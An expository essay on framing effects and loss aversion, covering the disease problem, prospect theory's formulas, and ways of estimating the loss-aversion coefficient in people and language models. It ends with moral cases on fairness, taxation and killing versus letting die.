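# Loss aversion and gain-loss framing in the moral judgments of people and language models

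## The disease problem and prospect theory

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same outcomes differently. Life-and-death decisions are an obvious place to look for one, because a writer can describe almost any of them by how many people live or how many die. Psychologists have studied framing in these decisions for more than four decades, and researchers now put the same kind of question to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Much of this work builds on the disease problem, a question about an epidemic, and on prospect theory, which the problem's inventors used to explain people's answers.

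Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave the disease problem to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. In the problem, the United States is preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and the student must choose between a program with a certain result and one that is a gamble. One group read the programs' results described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

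| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 students) | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Loss (155 students) | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die. On the usual reading, which some researchers dispute, the two sure options therefore describe the same outcome, and so do the two gambles. The framing gap (the percentage choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording) is 50 points. No student saw both versions, so the data can't show whether any individual's choice changed with the wording. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss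 wording.

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. Both programs save 200 people on average. The theory allows a person to prefer either the certain 200 (risk aversion) or the gamble (risk seeking), but it does not allow the same person to switch from the first to the second because the wording changes from "saved" to "die".

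The direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size. *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980), a technical report from the year before, gives 76 and 13 percent for the sure option, a gap of 63 points. The respondents came from the same two universities, and the wording was nearly the same, except that the 1981 version adds that the figures in the problem are exact scientific estimates. Both texts also report the reversal among physicians and university faculty, but give no numbers for them.

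### How prospect theory values an outcome

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) had already published the explanation in *Prospect Theory*, where they proposed that people attach value to changes rather than to the final state in which a choice leaves them. An outcome counts as a gain or a loss relative to a starting state, called the reference point. They compare this to touch, where the same object feels hot or cold depending on the temperature to which the hand has adapted.

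In the disease problem, the wording changes the reference point. The word "saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and see the 200 survivors as a gain, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and see the same outcome as a loss of 400 lives.

The second piece of the theory is the value function, which turns the size of a gain or loss into its subjective value. It flattens out in both directions. The step from a gain of $10 to one of $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same holds for losses. It is also steeper on the loss side. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote this as a formula with two branches:

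- for gains, v(x) = x^α
- for losses, v(x) = −λ(−x)^β

The exponents α and β set the curvature, and a value below 1 means that each additional unit counts for less than the one before. The coefficient λ sets the strength of loss aversion. At λ = 1, a loss weighs as much as a gain of the same size, and above 1 it weighs more. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to 25 graduate students' choices between money gambles and sure amounts. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25, though later estimates of λ vary.

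The third part of prospect theory is probability weighting. People multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight w(p) instead of its stated probability p. The weight is too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones. Certainty keeps its full weight of 1, which makes a sure gain more attractive, and a sure loss worse, relative to a likely one. Tversky and Kahneman found this with lives as well as money. Most respondents thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80 percent chance of losing 100. When both probabilities were divided by ten, most preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 to an 8 percent chance of losing 100. Expected utility theory cannot produce that switch, because dividing both probabilities by the same number doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility.

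### The calculation

To calculate prospect theory's prediction for the disease problem, we can set both exponents at 0.88 and leave the probabilities unweighted for now.

- Lives saved: the sure option is worth 200^0.88 ≈ 106. The gamble is worth one third of 600^0.88, or about 93. The sure option wins.
- Lives lost: the sure option is worth −λ × 400^0.88 ≈ −195λ. The gamble is worth −λ times two thirds of 600^0.88, or about −186λ. The gamble is the lesser evil.

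The curvature of the value function explains the students' reversal. Each additional life saved adds less value than the last, so saving 200 lives is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, which favours the sure option. Each additional death also adds less weight than the last, so 400 deaths weigh more than two thirds as much as 600, which favours the gamble when the options are described as deaths.

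Loss aversion does not explain this reversal. The coefficient λ multiplies both sides of the loss comparison, so it cancels and leaves 195 against 186 whatever its value. A person with λ = 1, who minds a loss no more than he enjoys an equal gain, should reverse just as a person with λ = 5 does. With strong loss aversion but no curvature (λ = 2.25 and exponents of 1), the sure loss is worth −2.25 × 400 = −900 and the gamble is worth −2.25 × 2/3 × 600 = −900. A person with these values is indifferent between the two options under both the loss wording and the gain wording.

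λ can affect the percentages if people choose somewhat at random, but more reliably when the options differ more in value. It increases the difference on the loss side from about 9 to about 21, so a larger majority would choose the gamble. But λ can only strengthen a preference that curvature has already created.

Loss aversion does affect choices that weigh a gain against a loss. In an even bet to win or lose $100, λ multiplies only the loss, and most people turn such bets down. Wording can also trigger loss aversion when there is no risk. Tversky and Kahneman cite the economist Richard Thaler's example of credit-card companies, which wanted shops to call the difference between two prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge because customers give up a discount more readily than they accept a surcharge. Calling the difference a surcharge turns a forgone gain into a loss, so λ applies.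 Loss aversion can therefore explain some effects of gain and loss wording, but the disease problem, the most famous of these effects, is not evidence for it.

Restoring the decision weights changes the size of the differences between the options. The 1992 weighting formula is w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It gives a one-third chance of a gain a weight of about 0.34, which is almost undistorted. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, likewise finds that weight and probability coincide at about 1/3. A two-thirds chance of a loss receives a weight of only about 0.56. The gain comparison therefore hardly changes, at 106 for the certain option against 94 for the gamble, while the loss comparison widens from 195 against 186 to 195 against 157. Much of the preference for the gamble under the loss wording may therefore come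 from the extra weight given to a certain loss over a probable one.

Kahneman and Tversky warned that decision weights can produce both risk aversion and risk seeking even when the value function is a straight line. On the 1992 estimates, however, weighting alone does not produce the reversal in the disease problem. With a straight-line value function, the gamble would be worth about 202 saved lives against a sure 200, and about 338 lost lives against a sure 400, so it would be preferred under both wordings, though only barely in the first. Someone who gave a one-third chance slightly less than one-third weight would still reverse without any curvature, and one pair of percentages is not enough to distinguish that person from someone whose reversal depends on curvature. Neither explanation involves λ.

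The probability weights also limit where a reversal should occur. Suppose the sure program saves 570 of the 600 people, and the gamble has a 95 percent chance of saving everybody and a 5 percent chance of saving nobody. With the same estimates, the sure program has the higher value under the gain wording, at 266 against 221. It is also the better option under the loss wording, where 30 certain deaths count as a loss of 20 and the 5 percent chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of 31 (both before multiplying by λ). Prospect theory therefore predicts that people will choose the sure program in both versions, so finding no reversal with these numbers would not be evidence against the theory.

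The explanation has two weaknesses. First, the exponents come from choices about money, and people may not value lives along the same curve. The calculation shows that modest curvature is enough to explain the students' choices, but not that the students valued lives in this way. Second, the theory takes the reference point as given, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory of framing is available. They give the example of a bettor at the race track who has lost $140 during the day and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. If he counts from his present position, he may win $140 or lose $10. If he counts from the morning, he may get back to zero or end $150 down, and the theory predicts that he will be keener on the bet. Both starting points are natural, and the formulas don't determine which one he uses. In the disease problem, the words "saved" and "die"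 seem to set the reference point, but this is an assumption about how people read the problem.

### Framing and reflection

Prospect theory explains the disease problem only if the wording moves the reference point and people treat risk differently on the two sides of it. The second condition is called the reflection effect. People avoid risk when choosing between gains, and seek it when the payoffs themselves, not just the wording, change to losses.

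Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated it with hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds, at a time when a family's median net income was about 3,000 a month. Of 95 respondents, 80 percent preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. With the signs reversed, 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. The two problems describe different outcomes, not the same outcomes in different words, so a person may avoid risk in the first and seek it in the second without contradicting himself.

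Framing changes how an outcome is described without changing the outcome. In a monetary example from the same paper, one group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000; 84 percent took the certain 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000; only 31 percent took the certain loss. Both groups faced the same final amounts, 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, and the second problem described the options as losses only because the starting amount was larger.

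The two effects are easy to confuse, even in print. Fagley (1993), in *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects*, corrected an article in a leading psychology journal that had labelled framing effects as reflection effects, and added that the evidence for both is more variable than the article's readers might think. The difference matters when testing a person or a model. An experiment that changes "win $100" to "lose $100" measures reflection, but does not test whether the respondent would answer the same question differently if it were reworded. A respondent with a strong reflection effect may also show no framing gap, if he notices that 400 deaths out of 600 leave 200 survivors and judges both versions from the same starting point.

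A language model can answer the same problem differently each time, because it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word and the software picks among them at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the likeliest candidates, and near zero the answer hardly varies. Researchers therefore put each version of a problem to the model many times, in a fresh conversation each time, and count how often it chooses the sure option. The framing gap is the difference in that rate between wordings. Like the 50-point gap of 1981, it is a difference in percentages, but it comes from repeated answers by one system rather than answers from many people.

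## Loss aversion and how it is measured in people and models

Because λ cancels out of problems like the disease problem, researchers measure it with mixed gambles, which can bring either a gain or a loss. Typically, respondents say whether they would play a coin-flip game in which they win one amount on heads and lose another on tails.

### From a coin flip to a coefficient

Suppose a man will risk $100 on a fair coin only if he can win at least $200, and insists on the same two-to-one ratio at any stake. At exactly $200 he doesn't mind whether he plays, so the gamble is worth the same to him as refusing it, which is zero. If value rises in a straight line with money and he weighs heads and tails equally, then:

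- ½ × 200 − ½ × λ × 100 = 0
- λ = 200 ÷ 100 = 2

On these assumptions λ is the smallest ratio of gain to loss at which a person will play.

The same man's choices imply a different λ under other assumptions. If value flattens with the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, λ is 2^0.88, or about 1.84. Adding their decision weights, which are 0.42 for an even chance of a gain and 0.45 for an even chance of a loss, lowers it to about 1.7. Two studies can therefore report different coefficients for people who behave identically, and a person's λ can be fairly compared with a language model's only if both were calculated with the same formula.

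Experimenters often use a list of steadily worse bets to find the gain-to-loss ratio at which someone stops accepting them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) fixed the gain at $6 and raised the loss from $2 in steps of a dollar. If a respondent accepted a loss of $4 but refused one of $5, the threshold lay between the two, so the researchers averaged 6/4 and 6/5 and recorded a λ of 1.35.

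The method is easy to follow but coarse. An even bet to win or lose $6 is worth nothing on average, so a respondent who gives gains and losses equal weight could reasonably accept or refuse it. The formula gives him a λ of 1.10 if he refuses it and 0.93 if he accepts it but refuses the next bet, even though his attitude to losses is the same in both cases.

Lists also fail when respondents have no single threshold. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) used two such lists in an experiment, and 27.5 percent of subjects switched more than once in one list and 28.8 percent in the other.

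A choice model can use inconsistent answers as well as consistent ones. It treats each answer as partly random and gives the probability of accepting a bet that wins G or loses L. In its simplest form, with value again a straight line:

- P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d × (½G − ½λL)))

The new parameter, d, measures decisiveness. When d is near zero, the respondent accepts about half of all bets, whatever the amounts. When d is large, the respondent nearly always takes the option they value more. A computer finds the values of λ and d that make the recorded answers most probable. Roughly, λ comes from the ratio of gain to loss at which acceptance passes 50 percent, and d comes from how sharply acceptance rises around that point. This method suits language models because their answers vary from run to run.

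A respondent may also turn down bets for a reason that has nothing to do with the size of the loss. Imagine a woman who weighs gains and losses equally but dislikes gambling, so she accepts a bet only if it gains her at least $5 on average. She would risk $10 only for a prize of at least $20, and an experimenter who saw only that choice would conclude that her λ was 2. But she would risk $100 for a prize of $110, while a person with a λ of 2 would want $200.

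A constant, c, in the choice model can absorb this reluctance:

- P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d × (½G − ½λL))))

A negative c makes every bet less acceptable by the same amount, while the effect of λ grows with the possible loss. If the model omits c, this general reluctance to bet will affect the estimate of another parameter, most likely λ in mixed gambles. The experiment also needs bets of different sizes, because at a single stake either parameter could explain the same refusals.

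In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had models choose between even-odds gambles and sure amounts. Llama-4-maverick took the gamble in 31.9 percent of the trials where it had the higher expected value (the average payoff) and in 22.8 percent of those where it had the lower. The model mostly declined to gamble and the amounts made little difference, so it would be a mistake to call its behavior loss aversion.

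### The human estimates and the dispute over them

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the loss aversion coefficient, λ, at 2.25. The largest synthesis since then, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), found a slightly lower mean of 1.955 across 607 estimates from 150 articles, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

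Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two smaller syntheses with even lower estimates. Neumann and Böckenholt covered 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands and estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart covered 17 studies of lotteries that mix gains and losses and estimated 1.31.

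*Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94 percent of the items, with some weakening. This is good evidence for the reflection effect and for the extra weight people give to certain outcomes. The study is sometimes also cited in support of loss aversion, but its problems compare gains with gains and losses with losses. They include no mixed gambles, so we can't use them to estimate λ.

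Critics dispute different parts of the evidence for loss aversion. Gal and Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, question the findings from outside gambling. People ask more for a mug they own than they would pay to acquire it, and they tend to stay with whatever option they already have. Loss aversion would produce both patterns, but so would inertia, since someone who neither sells a mug nor buys one may just be leaving things as they are. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, takes a similar view of this evidence. He thinks the evidence from risky bets may be better, but that it shows a conditional effect, which typically needs material stakes, rather than a general principle.

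Inertia can also affect coin-flip studies. Refusing a bet usually leaves a person's situation unchanged, so a preference for doing nothing would show up as the general reluctance that c is meant to measure.

Another criticism is that measured loss aversion depends on the amounts offered. Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, varied the range of gains and losses that participants saw. Participants looked loss averse when gains covered a wider range than losses. The effect disappeared when the ranges were equal and reversed when losses covered the wider range. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people judge an amount by how it ranks among the others. If gains run up to $40 and losses only to $20, a $15 loss is among the worst losses, while a $15 gain is among the smaller gains. An experimenter who expects loss aversion has good reason to offer larger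 gains than losses, because otherwise most participants should refuse nearly every gamble, but this choice may help produce the expected result.

Yechiam has raised the same kind of objection to the meta-analysis. Yechiam and Tarabeih report that Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed the data of Brown and colleagues using only lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order. The mean λ for these lotteries was 1.07, which did not differ significantly from equal weighting.

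Defenders of loss aversion have answered in two ways. Brown and colleagues recorded features of each study's design and found that few were substantially correlated with the mean estimate, which counts against the idea that loss aversion is an artefact of one bad method. Mrkva and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, argued that the strength of the effect varies with other factors but that critics had been too quick to declare it nonexistent. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a public record of replications, reports that Zeif and Yechiam (2022) obtained the same findings with the original set-up. They then ran five studies with 2,001 participants, using symmetrical gains and losses in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts.

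These results can all be right. People often give losses more weight than gains, but how much more depends on the stakes and on the other bets in the experiment, and with small, symmetrical amounts the extra weight may be close to zero. The usual loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 is therefore a poor benchmark for a language model choosing between bets of a few dollars.

### Fitting λ to language models

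Early work suggested that models loosely resemble people. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia and colleagues, 2024) fitted prospect theory to the choices of several commercial chatbots and found broadly human patterns, including loss aversion, with large differences between the systems. *LLM Economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) used utility theory to compare models with people and with an ideal rational agent, and concluded that the models were not quite like either. The systems in both papers are now several generations old.

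More recent estimates of λ from mixed gambles mostly lie near 1. Marks and Vollberg tested nine models, running each as 30 simulated participants, with gains and losses between £0.20 and £12. Their estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. For the two models they studied most closely, the estimates ranged from 1.07 to 1.28 (kimi-k2.5) and from 1.005 to 1.04 (gpt-5-nano). *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which also used gambles with even odds of a gain or a loss, found a λ of about 1 for the reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models when the prompt had no emotional content.

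Marks and Vollberg compare their figures with the human benchmarks of 2.25 and 1.96 and conclude that the models show little loss aversion. The conclusion holds, but the models may differ from people less than this comparison suggests, because Zeif and Yechiam also find little loss aversion in people when the stakes are small.

Estimates just above 1 may not reflect extra weight on losses. Five of the nine models took the gamble in at least 94 percent of trials where it had the higher expected value and in no more than 10 percent where it had the lower. When the two options had equal expected value, most models chose the sure one. In a mixed gamble, a λ of 1.005 is enough to reproduce that behaviour, because it makes a break-even bet slightly unfavourable and changes almost nothing else. ChatGPT-4o's λ in *Mimicry Without Understanding* may have the same explanation. It averaged 1.09 when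 the model had read nothing beforehand, close to the 1.10 scored by a respondent who maximises expected value and declines the break-even bet.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the same nine models to rate how a win or a loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each outcome was in a separate prompt, eight of the nine rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini-3-flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway down. This asymmetry largely disappeared in the models' choices, so a model's ratings of how losses would feel can't replace a λ estimated from its decisions.

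Yechiam and Tarabeih also found that a model's λ can change with what it has just read. They gave ChatGPT-4o and a Qwen model, both released in 2024, the abstract of one of three meta-analyses before offering the $6 lotteries. ChatGPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues, which reports strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after Yechiam and Zeif's, which reports almost none. The Qwen model's λ changed much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this mimicry, but the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the effect may come from following that instruction.

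Another of their experiments doesn't have that weakness. The models read about an invented study in which most people either avoided losses or sought gains, and then said which lotteries they would accept themselves. The Qwen model's λ was 1.74 after the loss-averse version and 0.93 or 0.94 after the gain-seeking one. ChatGPT-4o's λ was about 1.24 after the loss-averse version and 1.07 after the gain-seeking one. Changing the invented study's size from 10,583 participants to 43 made almost no difference. A researcher who explains loss aversion in the prompt before measuring it is therefore likely to find more of it.

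### When the choices don't follow the theory

A fitting program always returns a λ, even for a respondent whose choices do not depend on gains and losses. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore checked how well prospect theory described each model's choices before interpreting the fitted coefficients. They used 35 pairs of lotteries that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen had designed for a survey in Vietnam, including a series of mixed gambles for estimating λ, and presented each pair to a model 256 times.

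They judged the fit by mean absolute error and McFadden's pseudo-R². The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of safe choices, and they wanted it to be no more than 0.20. McFadden's pseudo-R² measures how much better the theory predicts choices than a coin toss does, and they required at least 0.10.

| Model | λ | Mean absolute error | Pseudo-R² | Meets both criteria |
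|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.570 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.909 | 0.257 | 0.067 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.213 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.000 | 0.115 | 0.206 | Yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.499 | 0.134 | 0.225 | Yes |

Qwen2.5-14B has the most human-looking loss-aversion coefficient in the table (λ = 1.909), but the theory's predictions miss the model's actual rate of safe choices by about 26 percentage points on average. This λ is only the best-fitting value for a formula that fits the model poorly, so it gives no good reason to expect the model to turn down a particular bet.

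Even a model that passes both tests may have an unreliable λ. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest error of the seven, yet its λ of 0.010 would mean that it gives losses a hundredth of the weight of gains. Wang and colleagues treat this as a value at the edge of the search and a sign of irregular choices. GPT-5-Mini's λ of 4.000 may also be a limit of the search, because it is such a round number. A model that kept choosing the same option because of its label or its place in the question could end up with a λ at one of these extremes without weighing the losses at all.

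The choice rule may also make the results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues left out a separate decisiveness parameter, in effect fixing d at 1, so the remaining coefficients reflect both what a model prefers and how consistently it chooses. They also switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to reason step by step without calculating expected values. This brings the test closer to the quick, intuitive answers that economists ask people for, but we learn less about how those two models would handle a bet without that instruction.

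The second half of the study replaced numerical probabilities with epistemic markers, which are words such as "likely" or "doubtful". Wang and colleagues first worked out what probability each of 14 markers represented for each model. They had the model choose between two chances of the same prize, one given as a percentage and the other in words, and found the percentage at which it chose each option half the time. If a model was evenly split between "somewhat likely" and 65 percent, for example, the marker's value for that model was 65 percent. They then ran the lotteries again with pairs of markers whose values were close to the original probabilities.

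When verbal markers such as "unlikely" replaced percentages, the curvature of the value function changed little in most models, but λ and the probability weighting shifted more, which suggests that λ is not a stable property of a model. Mistral-7B's estimates varied widely and sometimes hit the limits of the search, while Qwen2.5-32B's moved less. Part of the shift in λ may come from how the markers were assigned probabilities. The calibration used only prizes, and a model might treat "unlikely" as a different probability for a loss than for a win. Even if so, a λ measured with percentages would be an unreliable guide to the same model's behaviour when someone describes the risk in ordinary words.

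### Separating λ from decisiveness

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people three pairs of options, each in a gain version and a loss version. In the loss version of one pair, respondents chose between losing $3,500 for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing $5,000. None of the pairs mixed a gain with a loss, which is a basic problem for measuring loss aversion.

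When both options are losses, as in the disease problem, λ only scales the difference in value between them, and the choice model then multiplies that difference by the decisiveness d. The predicted probability therefore depends only on the product d × λ, so a respondent with a λ of 2 and a d of 10 is indistinguishable from one with a λ of 20 and a d of 1. Someone who almost always picks the better of two losses may care a great deal about losses or may just choose consistently.

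Ge and colleagues therefore dropped λ from their main analysis. They fitted separate decisiveness values for gains and losses, and used the loss value divided by the gain value as a proxy for loss aversion. A ratio above 1 means the respondent reacts more strongly to a difference between two losses than to an equal difference between two gains.

The ratio equals λ if a respondent is equally decisive about gains and losses. When every question involves only gains or only losses, the two versions of the model are the same formula, with λ × d in the standard version taking the place of the loss decisiveness in the replacement, so they should give the same answers. The table compares λ from the standard version with the ratio calculated from the replacement's published values. Both are for options described by their payoffs and probabilities.

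| Respondent | λ in the standard version | Ratio of loss to gain decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1000 | 0.85 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1000 | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.89 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.58 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| People | 66 | below 0.001 |

Only Gemini-2.5-Flash gets nearly the same number both ways. The values of 1000 are the upper limit that Ge and colleagues set for the search. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 answer so consistently that any large decisiveness value predicts their choices about equally well, so the search could stop at almost any of them. Being close to 1 does not make their ratios of 0.85 and 0.80 more informative. GPT-5.1's curvature estimate is unstable in the same way. The reported value is 0.87, which lies outside the 95 percent interval of 1.28 to 1.35.

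The figures for people are stranger, because read as loss aversion, a λ of 66 would make them extremely averse to losses, while a ratio below 0.001 would make them almost indifferent to losses. The ratio is so low because the fitted decisiveness for losses is 0.01, which amounts to choosing at random. But Ge and colleagues pooled the 360 participants into one set of percentages, so an even split between two losses could come from people who each have a firm preference. The interval for that decisiveness also runs from 0.01 to 189, so the data hardly constrain it.

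The replacement avoids calling a quantity λ when these questions can't isolate it, but it still can't compare losses with gains. A person who finds it hard to choose between two losses might still refuse to stake $100 for a chance of winning $150, and only a mixed gamble would show this.

Ge and colleagues advise against treating their parameters as precise estimates, and the ratio changes with the presentation. When they replaced the stated probabilities with lists of past payoffs, GPT-4.1's decisiveness fell from 205 to 0.01 for gains and rose from 0.01 to 39 for losses.

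## Losses and forgone gains in moral judgment

Researchers estimate λ from bets in which people risk their own money. Loss aversion would have a moral counterpart if people thought it worse to take $100 from a woman than to withhold $100 she would otherwise have received. Either act leaves her $100 poorer than she would have been, but only taking the money leaves her with less than she started with.

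### Fair wages and prices

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, found this pattern in opinions about firms. In 1984 and 1985 they telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver, read them short scenarios in which a firm changed a price or a wage, and asked whether the change was fair. No respondent heard both versions of a contrasting pair. In each of the three pairs below, the firm's action costs people about the same amount in both versions. Each version had 98 to 130 respondents.

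| The firm imposes a loss | Called it unfair | The firm reduces or cancels a gain | Called it unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts wages by 7%, with no inflation | 62% | Raises wages by 5%, with inflation at 12% | 22% |
| Prices a popular car $200 above list price | 71% | Ends a $200 discount on the car | 42% |
| Cuts wages by 10% | 61% | Ends a 10% annual bonus | 20% |

A 5 percent raise with 12 percent inflation reduces what a wage will buy by about 6 percent, which is nearly as bad for workers as a 7 percent pay cut. Respondents were still almost three times as likely to object to the cut. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by saying that people measure gains and losses against a reference transaction, usually the most recent wage or price. A raise is a gain relative to last year's wage, even if prices have risen faster. The car buyer pays $200 more than before in both versions, but when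 the dealer ends a discount, respondents can compare the new price with the list price and see the change as the end of a gain.

Loss aversion would produce these answers, but so would other things. Some respondents may have ignored inflation. Others may think of a bonus as something a firm pays in good years and a wage as something it has agreed to pay. They could then object to the wage cut as a broken agreement even if they gave losses and gains equal weight.

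Answers to another pair of questions suggest that agreements and expectations do matter. A photocopying shop pays its one employee $9 an hour, and after a local factory closes, similar shops start hiring at $7. If the owner cuts the employee's pay to $7, 83 percent of respondents call it unfair, but only 27 percent do if the employee leaves and the owner pays a replacement $7. The existing employee has a claim to the $9 wage, which Kahneman and colleagues call an entitlement, and the replacement does not. They add that a reference transaction creates an entitlement because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just, and that terms that seem unfair at first can become the standard in time.

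### A tax on the childless

The economist Thomas Schelling devised an example in which the reference point depends only on how a tax law is written. Many countries reduce a family's income tax if it has children. Schelling asked his students whether the reduction should be larger for rich families than for poor ones, and they said no. He then asked them to imagine a tax law that treats a family with children as the standard case and adds a surcharge for couples without any. The students also rejected the idea that poor childless couples should pay as large a surcharge as rich ones.

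These answers contradict each other, because the reduction and the surcharge are the same sum of money, the difference between what a couple pays with and without children. Suppose the difference is $1,000 at every income. The students should accept this as a reduction, since rich parents get no more than poor ones, but reject it as a surcharge, since poor childless couples pay as much extra as rich ones. A government that makes the surcharge larger for the rich must also give rich parents a larger reduction.

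The example shows how far a moral opinion can depend on the reference point, but it does not show loss aversion. A student with a λ of 1 could give both answers if he wanted whichever adjustment he was considering to favor the poor. Colombo (2018) adds in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* that people persistently disagree about how to evaluate the case, so the students' answers are not universal.

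### Horowitz's argument about killing and letting die

If a change of baseline can reverse an opinion about tax, it might also explain more basic moral convictions. Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical Intuitions and Psychological Theory*, argued that it explains why people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, a principle that philosophers call the doctrine of doing and allowing. Her target was Warren Quinn, who had defended the principle with two cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot:

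- **Drowning:** you can save five people from drowning, or one person somewhere else, but not all six.
- **Driving:** five people are in danger, and you can reach them in time only by driving over a person trapped on the road, which will kill him.

Quinn thinks it is permissible to save the five in the drowning case but not in the driving case, and many readers agree. Saving the five means one person dies in both cases, so the numbers can't explain the difference. According to Quinn, the cases differ because the driver kills someone, while the rescuer in the drowning case only lets someone die.

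Horowitz thought prospect theory could explain the same intuitions without any moral principle. Dreisbach (2012), in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, goes through her argument in detail. In outline, it runs:

1. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.
2. The word "kill" suggests a reference point at which the person is alive, so his death counts as a loss. The words "fail to save" suggest one at which he is already dead, so his death counts as a forgone gain.
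3. A loss weighs more than a forgone gain of the same size, so killing a person seems worse than failing to save one.
4. This way of counting is a fact about human psychology and has no moral weight.
5. Intuitions about the rescue cases therefore don't support the view that doing harm is morally worse than allowing it.

Horowitz uses the disease problem as evidence that prospect theory applies to decisions about lives. Her argument depends on losses of life weighing more than forgone gains, but the disease problem can't show that they do, because the loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out of it. The fairness surveys are closer to the evidence she needs, although they concern wages and prices.

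Even if losses of life weigh more than gains, the difference may be too small to explain why someone would refuse to kill one person to save five. If the driver counts the rescue of the five as a gain and the death of the trapped person as a loss, then on Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, saving five has a value of 5^0.88, or about 4.1, and killing one has a value of −2.25, so the driver should drive on. For him to stop, λ would have to exceed 4.1, or 57 if driving on would save 100 people. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save 100 is probably not just weighing losses more heavily.

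Horowitz's own calculations, as Dreisbach reconstructs them, have the same problem. Horowitz counts in whole lives, and her reference point is one death in the drowning case and one survivor in the driving case.

| Case | Save the five | The alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning | +5 | −3 (save the one) | 8 |
| Driving | +3 (kill the one) | −4 (spare the one) | 7 |

By these sums, saving the five is better in both cases. The sums can explain why the reason for saving them feels a little weaker when it involves killing, since the difference falls from eight lives to seven. But they still favor driving on, and Quinn's intuition is that driving on would be wrong. The comparison also requires people to measure both cases on one scale. Horowitz doubted that they generally do, and prospect theory does not assume it.

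### Replies from Kamm and van Roojen

Kamm (1998) discussed the work of Kahneman and Tversky in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*. According to Colombo's summary, she holds that the distinction between losses and gains concerns the outcome for a person, that the distinction between doing and allowing concerns how an agent brings that outcome about, and that neither distinction can replace the other.

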